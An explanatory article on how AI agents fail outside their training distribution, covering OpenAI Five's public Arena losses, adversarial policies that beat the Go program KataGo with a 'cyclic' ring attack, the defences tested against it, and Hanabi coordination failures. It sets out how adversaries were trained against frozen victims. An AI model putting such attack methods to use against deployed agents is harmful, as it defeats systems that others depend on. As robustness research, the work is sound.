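# Testing AI agents on situations they were not trained for

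## What a win rate measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Chess programs and the software that drives robotaxis are both agents. Developers mostly grade agents by a contest score, which is a win rate, rating or success rate under the fixed rules and typical conditions of one contest or benchmark. One example is the share of its tournament games that a chess program wins. Contest scores are easy to collect and compare, and a high score usually means that the agent is good at the contest. However, an agent with a high score can still do badly in situations that the contest rarely or never contains. This problem motivated DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, a US military research programme that has now finished. AI systems had beaten the best human players at Go and chess, where the rules are rigid, but they coped badly with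 an adversary's surprise move, a change in the weather or unfamiliar terrain.

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it met in training, weighted by how often it met each. A car that learned to drive in Phoenix, for example, saw a lot of sunshine and almost no snow. A situation is out of distribution if training covered it rarely or not at all, as a blizzard is for that car. The tail is the set of situations that are individually rare and together make up a small share of what an agent meets, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A situation is novel if it violates an assumption that the agent or its designers relied on. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an underwater vehicle, designed for near-surface work along a coast, that strays near a volcanic vent, where unfamiliar currents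 push upwards and chemical reactions degrade its batteries. These categories overlap but are not the same. A rare Phoenix downpour is in the tail, but it isn't novel if the designers planned for rain.

### OpenAI Five and its Arena

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's Ancient, the central building of a team's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the game, consists of five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The network learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of game time over ten months. On 13 April 2019, the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

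Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in the project's technical paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did not think the match settled much about unusual play. So from 18 to 21 April OpenAI let the public play against the system, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out whether people could exploit it. There was reason to expect that they could, because players had exploited an earlier OpenAI bot for one-on-one Dota in 2017. That bot had beaten several top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let players at a tournament try to beat it by any means, over more than 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the tricks that worked. In one, the player repeatedly lured the creeps, the game's small computer-controlled soldiers, into a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell by attrition. Irpan (2019), blogging the day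 after the OG match, predicted that somebody in the Arena would find a similar trick.

According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) in the Arena, where it faced 3,193 teams. It lost the other 42 games to 29 teams.

OpenAI counted all 3,140 games that human teams abandoned as wins. Teams often quit once they were losing, and some quit right after hero selection, before play began. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The win rate hardly changes, but the loss rate nearly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.02%. Most of the teams that quit would probably have lost, so the true win rate is likely closer to the official figure.

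The restrictions on the game matter more. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes in Dota 2 at the time. OpenAI also removed the items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts, not the network, decided the order of purchases and steered the courier that delivers them. By Irpan's count, 17 heroes allow 9,801,792 different line-ups for two teams. The same formula for 117 heroes gives about 4.5 × 10^16, more than four billion times as many. Many of those line-ups would play much alike, so the ratio overstates what was missing. Still, the 99.4% win rate was measured on the restricted game, and nobody measured the win rate on the full one.

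What of the teams that won? GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 459 games went by before the first human victory, which ONE Esports credits to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. One team then won ten games in a row. That leaves at most 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three further teams with three straight wins each, which these totals rule out.)

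ONE Esports reports that the ten-game team won by spreading out over the map, attacking buildings and avoiding the large team fights at which OpenAI Five excelled. The players killed enemy creeps early, which protected their own buildings, since buildings are much tougher when no creeps accompany the attackers. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and retreat. The bots were also slow to defend their own Ancient, so players who had bought items for damaging buildings could finish the game quickly once it was exposed. OpenAI had turned off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a plan that worked once could keep working.

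Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness and still found none of the easy exploits that beat human-programmed game bots. The evidence partly supports him. The players who beat the system had an average rating of 6,500, so some of the 42 losses may be ordinary defeats by strong opponents. The ten-game streak is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI Five had just won both games against the world champions. A team that then beat it ten times in a row had probably found an exploitable weakness. But the description of that weakness comes from one esports outlet, and the Arena lasted only four days. After OG's defeat, its player N0tail guessed, in an interview that Irpan relays, that his team would start winning very reliably with 50 games to practise, but no one tested this.

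### Rare combinations, changed rules and new opponents

"Unfamiliar" covers several different things, and the history of the Dota project has an example of each.

Sometimes an agent faces a new combination of familiar elements. In August 2017 a professional called Pajkatt beat the one-on-one bot by buying a magic wand, an ordinary item, unusually early. The bot had trained with a list of a few dozen item builds and had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the build to the list and trained the bot further. But a loss in an unusual game does not by itself show that unfamiliarity was the cause, because the agent may just have had a weak team. In August 2018 OpenAI let a live audience choose the heroes for OpenAI Five's side, and the audience deliberately chose a poor team. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began,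 and it lost. This suggests that the network could judge such a line-up fairly well.

A rule or a tool can also change. Until August 2018, OpenAI Five played with five invulnerable couriers, one per hero, while the normal game gives each team a single courier that enemies can kill. OpenAI then moved to the normal rule, trained with it for about a week, and lost two games to professional teams. OpenAI did not blame the new rule, and we can't tell from these two games whether it contributed to the losses, because the opponents were also much stronger than before and a third party had picked the heroes.

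An agent may also face opponents or partners who behave in ways it has not met before. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first agent, in March 2017, defeated other bots but "got confused against humans". The humans used the same rules and items but played differently. The agent began to beat them after OpenAI randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training, which made the games more varied. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is a much starker case because it loses to an opponent that most amateurs could beat.

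Rare combinations, changed rules and opponents call for different tests. A computer can generate rare combinations from a list of known elements. A changed rule is harder on the agent because it makes some of what the agent has learned false. Langley writes of expertise that is "incomplete or incorrect", and he and others have defined finer categories of change. An opponent can search for the agent's weaknesses and, once it finds one, make a previously rare situation common.

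### Why the average hides the tail

Let q be the share of situations that are novel to the agent. Then

overall score = (1 − q) × familiar score + q × novel score

Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of familiar situations and 20% of novel ones. If 1% of the situations it meets are novel, its overall score is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.982. If 20% are novel, the same agent scores 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.832.

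It is more worrying when an evaluator has only the overall score and must use the formula in reverse to infer how an agent handles novel situations. If q is 1%, an agent that failed in every novel situation would score 0.980, while one that handled them as well as familiar ones would score 0.990. The full range of ability in novel situations therefore changes the score by only one percentage point, and luck alone can change it by that much in a contest of a few hundred games.

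If the plan behind the ten-game winning streak was the only novel situation in the Arena, and OpenAI Five would always lose to it, then q was 10 in 7,257, or about 0.14%. Those ten losses lowered the win rate only from 99.56% to 99.42%. If half of all the teams had copied the plan with equal success, the win rate would have dropped to about 50%. Equal success is a big assumption, because the winning players were so skilled, but the 99.4% win rate could not have shown whether other teams would match them.

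A contest's rules, length and entrants fix q, but q can change in deployment. Dota 2 received an update about every two weeks, so a system that stopped training would have faced a slowly rising share of unfamiliar games. When people want the agent to fail, q depends on what they have discovered and how quickly they share it. An operator who uses a contest score as a forecast therefore assumes that q will stay the same in deployment, usually without checking.

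The formula is a simplification, because real situations range from familiar to strange with no clear line between them. A single novel score is also an average, so it can hide disastrous results on one kind of novelty among good results on others. Xue (2024), in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, raises the further problem of explaining a failure, using the example of a rescue drone that trains in simulation and then meets smoke, strong wind and survivors who signal in unexpected ways. If the drone fails, it may have adapted badly, or it may never have been good at finding survivors. A novel score of 0.20 suggests poor adaptation if the familiar score is 0.99, but general weakness if the familiar score is 0.25. Evaluators therefore need both scores, measured on tasks that are identical except for the novelty. They also usually have to create the novel situations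 deliberately, because rare events can take an enormous number of trials to occur by chance.

### How training on a contest leaves gaps

Training improves an agent's play in a situation roughly in proportion to how often that situation comes up. If a situation arises in one game in a million, perfect play there can add at most one win per million games, and the learning algorithm gets too few examples to learn perfect play. In self-play, the agent's own choices also determine which situations come up.

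Berner and colleagues give the example of Roshan, a powerful monster that sits at a fixed place on the Dota map. Early in training the agents were too weak to kill it, and they learned to stay away. Later they were strong enough, but they couldn't discover this because they no longer went near it. To address this, OpenAI set Roshan's health at random between zero and full in training games, so that some early visits succeeded.

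The same thing can happen with opponents. An agent that trains only against its latest version needs just enough strategies to beat that version and may forget how to deal with others, which Berner and colleagues call "strategy collapse". To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against older versions of itself. Each old version i had a weight w_i, and the system drew opponents with probability p_i proportional to e^(w_i). Whenever the current agent beat version i, w_i fell by η/(N × p_i), where N is the number of old versions and η is a constant of 0.01. When the agent lost, the weight did not change. Dividing by p_i cancels the effect of how often the system draws each opponent, so over many games w_i falls at a rate of η/N times the agent's win rate against version i. The weights of old versions that always lose therefore fall fastest, and the agent plays more of these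 games against versions that can still beat it.

The scheme is sensible, but every opponent in the pool is an earlier version of the agent. A plan that none of those versions tried therefore has no weight, however well it would work. The Arena team that split up, stayed invisible and avoided fights may have found such a plan, though only a search through the training games could confirm it.

Gaps also arise because a contest does not penalise a rule of thumb that works only there. For example, the extra couriers brought a constant stream of healing items, and OpenAI Five learned to attack relentlessly, keeping wounded heroes in fights when normal rules would have forced them to go home and heal. Continuing to attack and relying on the healing to arrive was correct in training, and the network never needed to learn why. The slow defence of the Ancient may have a similar origin. In self-play,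 the game was perhaps usually lost by the time an opponent could reach the Ancient, in which case neglecting it would have made almost no difference.

Designers can widen the training distribution, as OpenAI did by randomising heroes, items and starting conditions. This helps with variations that someone thought of, but even their coverage can be thinner than it looks. Berner and colleagues point out that a team with random items tends to be weaker, so the network encountered unusual items mostly when playing poor opponents. Adding variety also slows training. In small early-stage experiments, going from 17 heroes to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried pools of up to 25 heroes in the main project, its play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and did not reach professional level in time for the OG match. More training also cannot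 improve scripted components, because they do not learn. After the Arena, Brockman called them a clear weakness that training would not fix, in a tweet quoted by ONE Esports.

### When the training data is much of the internet

For OpenAI Five, "out of distribution" has a fairly definite meaning. The network learned only from its own games, not from human play, so anyone with the records could in principle look up whether a given situation had occurred in training. Many newer agents run on large language models, which learn from much of the text on the public internet, and for them this check mostly doesn't work.

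Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so it is hard to check whether a test situation appeared in it. Even with full access, a search for a test question would find exact copies but could easily miss a translation, a paraphrase, or a different puzzle with the same solution. An evaluator who invents a board game may have reinvented one that hobbyists discussed at length years ago. Developers also train these models further on tasks, tools and simulated environments, and outsiders seldom know which.

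It is also unclear when training should count as having covered a situation. A model's training text might include a thorough guide to recovering a corrupted database, even though the model has never had to recover one. Whether that situation is familiar depends on how well the model can act on what it has read, which is close to what the test was meant to measure. So a model may succeed from memory rather than by adapting, and its failure does not prove that the situation was new.

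Evaluators can write tasks after the model's training cutoff and keep them private, which makes a leak less likely, but the training data may still contain near-duplicates. It is often more informative to change a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Suppose the knights and bishops in chess swap starting squares. A model that reproduces standard openings instead of working from the altered position will soon propose an illegal move. The evaluator doesn't need access to the training data, only an assumption that holds in ordinary chess and demonstrably fails on the new board.

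## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a weak opponent

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Professional players practise against it and use it to analyse their games. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat that program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It plays far above human level, and Go is a contest between two players, so self-play might already have exposed and fixed its weaknesses.

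In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A weaker player can take a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game starts.

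### How KataGo chooses a move

CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* divides a Go player's thinking into intuition and simulation, and KataGo has a counterpart of each. For intuition, it has a neural network. Given any position, the network's "policy head" gives a probability for each possible next move, and its "value head" estimates the chance of winning. For simulation, KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result influences which moves the search follows next. Each repetition of this process is called a visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo plays the move the search favours.

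KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so training adjusts the policy head to imitate the search. Training also adjusts the value head to predict who won. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. By 2022, training had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in AI research at the time.

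KataGo plays better when it uses more visits per move. With no search, the 2022 network played at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best humans. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* (2026) reports that KataGo can consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation is roughly a visit, 4,096 visits take about three seconds and 10 million take over two hours.

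### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues worked with what they call gray-box access to KataGo. They could feed any position to its network and read the outputs, but could not see the internal weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. They also froze KataGo, so it did not learn from its losses.

The adversary, an agent trained to make one particular other agent fail, started from random weights. In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would move as it would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they are good Go. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to copy it. Wang and colleagues call this training method "victim-play".

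An untrained adversary that loses every game to a superhuman opponent has little to learn from, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo with no search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version, and eventually they increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. A game ends when both players pass, and those rules count some stones that human players would agree to treat as dead. The adversary won 99.9% of its games, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

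So they ran the procedure again on the patched version and found a quite different attack. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, its value head typically estimates a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

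Wang and colleagues also tested this "cyclic" adversary against unpatched KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games with KataGo at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Because 50 games is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 58% to 83%, but even the low end is remarkable against a program that spends more than an hour on each move. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more did not help, which suggests that its strategy doesn't depend on reading far ahead.

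Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers that share to 10%.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wu has proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer every point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. To count a large group's liberties, the network must pass tallies along the group from stone to stone. In effect, a stone receives a count of three liberties from the east, adds one of its own, and passes a total of four to the next stone west.

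This way of counting liberties gives the right answer for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because every branch has an end. In a ring, the count can go around more than once if nothing marks where it began. If the ring has eight liberties, a second lap brings the total to 16 and a third to 24, so a group on the verge of capture looks very safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu guesses that large rings whose safety is in real doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. An algorithm that kept track of which stones it had already counted would be harder to learn and would almost never help.

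There is decent evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer connected in a ring, though the group inside stayed surrounded, and KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. These results don't show that the network is literally double-counting liberties, and Wu was a little over 70% confident that the account is broadly right.

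He also knew about the misjudgement before anyone had built an attack on it. In a forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalls testing two other programs a couple of years earlier and finding that both had a lot of trouble with such groups. But to beat KataGo this way, an opponent also has to get it to build the ring, and the adversary was the first to do this automatically.

### Other programs and human players

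Wang and colleagues played the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, against two other superhuman programs with no further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even win rates this low are surprising, because a player who loses to amateurs should practically never beat a superhuman program, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

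Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that people outside the team ran on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was set to 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

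In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion with eight major titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very bad at the game, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people learned the method from a weak program built to beat strong ones. The method he described matches the cyclic attack. His remark is anecdotal, but he knows the top programs well.

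### Exploitability and ratings

The Elo system gives each player a single number, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average. Going by their games alone, the adversary's 97.3% would put it about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo is far stronger than every human professional, professionals are far stronger than amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of ratings can fit all of these results, because under any ratings, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. The result was a surprise because researchers had argued that strong players of real games like Go mostly follow this pattern.

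Exploitability measures something else, namely how much a best-responding opponent can gain against an agent. Let u(σ, π) be the average result that opponent σ gets against agent π, and let v be the value of the game, which is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Then

exploitability of π = (the maximum of u(σ, π) over all opponents σ) − v

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would each average 0.5. An agent's exploitability is how far its average score falls below 0.5 against the opponent best able to beat it, so it ranges from 0 for perfect play to 0.5 at worst. KataGo at 4,096 visits lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary, so its exploitability was at least about 0.47. At 10 million visits, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.22.

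These figures are lower bounds, because nobody can search all possible opponents in a game with around 10^172 positions. Finding a strong adversary proves that a weakness exists, but a search that fails to find one may have been too short or started in the wrong place.

Handicaps show how far the two measures can differ. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes patient territorial play in the deciding game, and Shin said he could not be confident of repeating the result. He needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo at ordinary Go, whereas Pelrine had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. That is a very large difference of 11 stones, although the two players faced different versions of KataGo, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

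A perfect player would also beat KataGo, so high exploitability alone doesn't show whether a failure is embarrassing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a test called human robustness. An agent fails if a hypothetical all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo clearly fails, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the small group inside the ring.

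### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each one, because a program can learn to stop a known attack without fixing the weakness behind it. The table gives the main results they report, including some from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Compute is the total computation used to train the adversary, as a share of that used to train its victim.

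| Victim | Attack | Compute | Adversary's wins at lower search | Adversary's wins at higher search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | modified ring | 13% | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | modified ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
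| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | ring with a small inner group | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Same | long ring ("atari" attack) | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | dense ring | 467% | 2.5% at 512 (original adversary) | 78% at 65,536 |

**Training on attack positions.** Wu began this defence in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the attack was already under way, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more varieties of the attack. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search, and all 50 games with 32 visits.

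But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against defended networks, it recovered, winning 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. A successor won 65% against the December 2023 network, which had been through a full year of the defence, but that fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to the training, and another adversary beat the May 2024 network 75% of the time at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This suggests that five more months of the defence added little protection. The rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker, because the adversaries had trained on different schedules.

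In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post that summarises the defence experiments, Wu points to the variety of ring fights as the reason KataGo doesn't learn the general lesson. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye; the group inside can be alive, dead or undecided; and every group involved has its own number of liberties. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them thoroughly, and what KataGo learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. Wu also expects each adversary to find one or two of the many flaws, more or less by chance, and then stick with them.

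If so, defenders need a wider range of attacks. One candidate is MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts with the attack on KataGo. MADRID searches directly for situations in which an agent goes wrong, without training an opponent. Its search algorithm collects many different failures instead of refining one.

One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network exploits a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. It was trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force. The rule almost never affects the right move,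 so the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The weakness is only two or three moves deep, and extra search fixes it fairly easily.

Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each adversary had learned specifically to exploit KataGo, unlike the older versions in OpenAI Five's pool.

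In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but it still lost to new ones. The ninth adversary, trained for longer than the others, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another, trained independently of the earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made KataGo harder to beat at high visit counts, at least for an attacker with a small budget.

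These compute budgets look smaller than they are because the victim's total includes all of KataGo's original training. Training the 81% adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of that total but 21% of the roughly 6,600 GPU-days added by the nine rounds. The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network beat the defended one in 66% of games.

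The rounds also showed that a failed attack proves little. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, which made those networks look robust. But the ninth adversary beat all of those networks. The three earlier adversaries had failed because they got stuck during training.

Every program known to be vulnerable to the ring used a convolutional network, so the architecture was a likely cause. A vision transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly, without passing it from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and they judge it close to the best human level at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

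The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, about the same as its result against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, although most of that went into the original adversary. The result is strong evidence that local message-passing can't be the whole reason for the weakness. It doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play produces too few rings to learn from. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, but they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

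A hybrid network gave a more hopeful result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) added transformer layers to a convolutional network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used 24 of the original adversary's games, and nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid. KataGo's first defence also looked excellent until someone trained a new adversary against it.

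KataGo is now moving to transformers. On 29 July 2026 its website announced the first official release to support them, described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and said that self-play would switch to them once enough contributors had upgraded. The claim that they are stronger is about ordinary play. The experiment with the vision transformer gives little reason to expect the new architecture to remove the ring weakness by itself, and Ke Jie's remarks came three weeks after the release. Properly testing whether the weakness remains would require training a new adversary against the 2026 networks.

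### Is the attack artificial?

The researchers had advantages that no ordinary opponent has. Their copy of KataGo never learned from its defeats, they could query it as often as they liked, and they used over 2,000 GPU-days to find a way to beat it. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and training a program to beat it, and asked whether you would really be the one who had beaten Carlsen.

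This objection partly applies to the 97% figure. That is KataGo's loss rate against an opponent that deliberately sets up the ring, so it is almost no evidence of how often KataGo fails in normal games. The passing trick is even more artificial, because it depends on a scoring convention and works only when KataGo searches very little. Wang and colleagues also concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

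However, the attacker needed extensive access only to find the ring. Pelrine used it without computer assistance against a bot he had no special access to. Assuming a frozen copy is also realistic, since anyone who downloads KataGo gets one. A defender could instead update the program while attackers are still probing it, a further defence that Tseng and colleagues suggest but did not test.

Ordinary play also seems unlikely to have revealed the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. If dangerous rings come up in one game in 1,000, losing every one of those games would lower KataGo's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Wu had seen the misjudgement in test positions, but only an opponent trained to win by any legal means showed that it could make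 KataGo lose nearly every game.

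## Team players that fail with unfamiliar partners

KataGo loses to an opponent that trained to beat it, but in a cooperative game, an agent can fail just as badly with a partner who is trying to help, because the two learned to play separately. Much of the research on this problem uses the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI and set two tasks. The first is to score well in a team that trained together, and the second is to play well with strangers after at most a few games. Programs soon came close to a perfect score on the first task, but the second has been much harder.

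### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players work together to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they place, so the maximum score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. To give a hint, a player points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and players regain them by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when all three are gone.

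Hints are scarce, so good teams use them to convey more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. Self-play can produce a code like this without any discussion, since both players are copies of the same agent. But the link between the colour and the action is arbitrary, so another training run could just as easily produce a different code.

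Suppose agent A has learned that "blue" means "play your leftmost card", while agent B has learned that it means "discard your leftmost card". Early in the game, B's leftmost card is a red 1, which would start the red pile. A hints "blue" to get B to play it, pointing out a blue card elsewhere in B's hand, but B follows its own code and discards the red 1. Later, A's leftmost card is a green 1 that the team no longer needs. B hints "blue" to get A to discard it, but A, following its own code, plays it and the team loses a life.

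### The cross-play table

To measure this problem, researchers train several agents separately and test every pair. Each row of the resulting table is the agent in the first seat, and each column is the agent in the second. For A and B, let the score be 1 if the listener does what the hinter meant and 0 if not:

| Hinter | A listens | B listens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is self-play. The other cells are cross-play, in which an agent plays with a partner it did not train with. Let J(i, j) be the average score when agent i takes the first seat and agent j the second. For S agents, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard definitions:

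self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of J(i, i) over all i

cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j

Agents A and B each score 1 in self-play but 0 in cross-play. Someone who looked only at their self-play scores would think both were perfect.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built these tables for four ways of training Hanabi agents. The first was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest learning method for Hanabi. The second added Other-Play, their own method, to SAD. The third instead added an auxiliary task, in which the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. The fourth added both. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the layout of the network, and ran 10,000 games for each pairing.

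| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, but the cross-play scores differ by up to almost 20. In one SAD pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card". The auxiliary task improved cross-play a great deal, although its designers had added it to improve ordinary play. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

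### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. The levers are indistinguishable, so the best they can do is choose at random and match one time in ten. Now suppose a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9 points. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the other nine levers and earn 1 point every time. But strangers who choose among those nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They do far better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

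Other-Play makes an agent find such choices by changing its training partner. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π, π), the score an agent π gets when it plays with a copy of itself. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so φ shuffles their names. When the agent hints "blue", its partner might receive the hint as "green" and also see all the blue cards and the blue pile as green.

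Five colours can be shuffled in 120 ways, and blue stays blue in only 24 of them. If A uses "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" and "green" to mean something else, its partner will usually misread the hint. The code no longer helps, so the agents learn not to use it. They can still use hints literally, because the partner still learns which of its cards belong on which pile.

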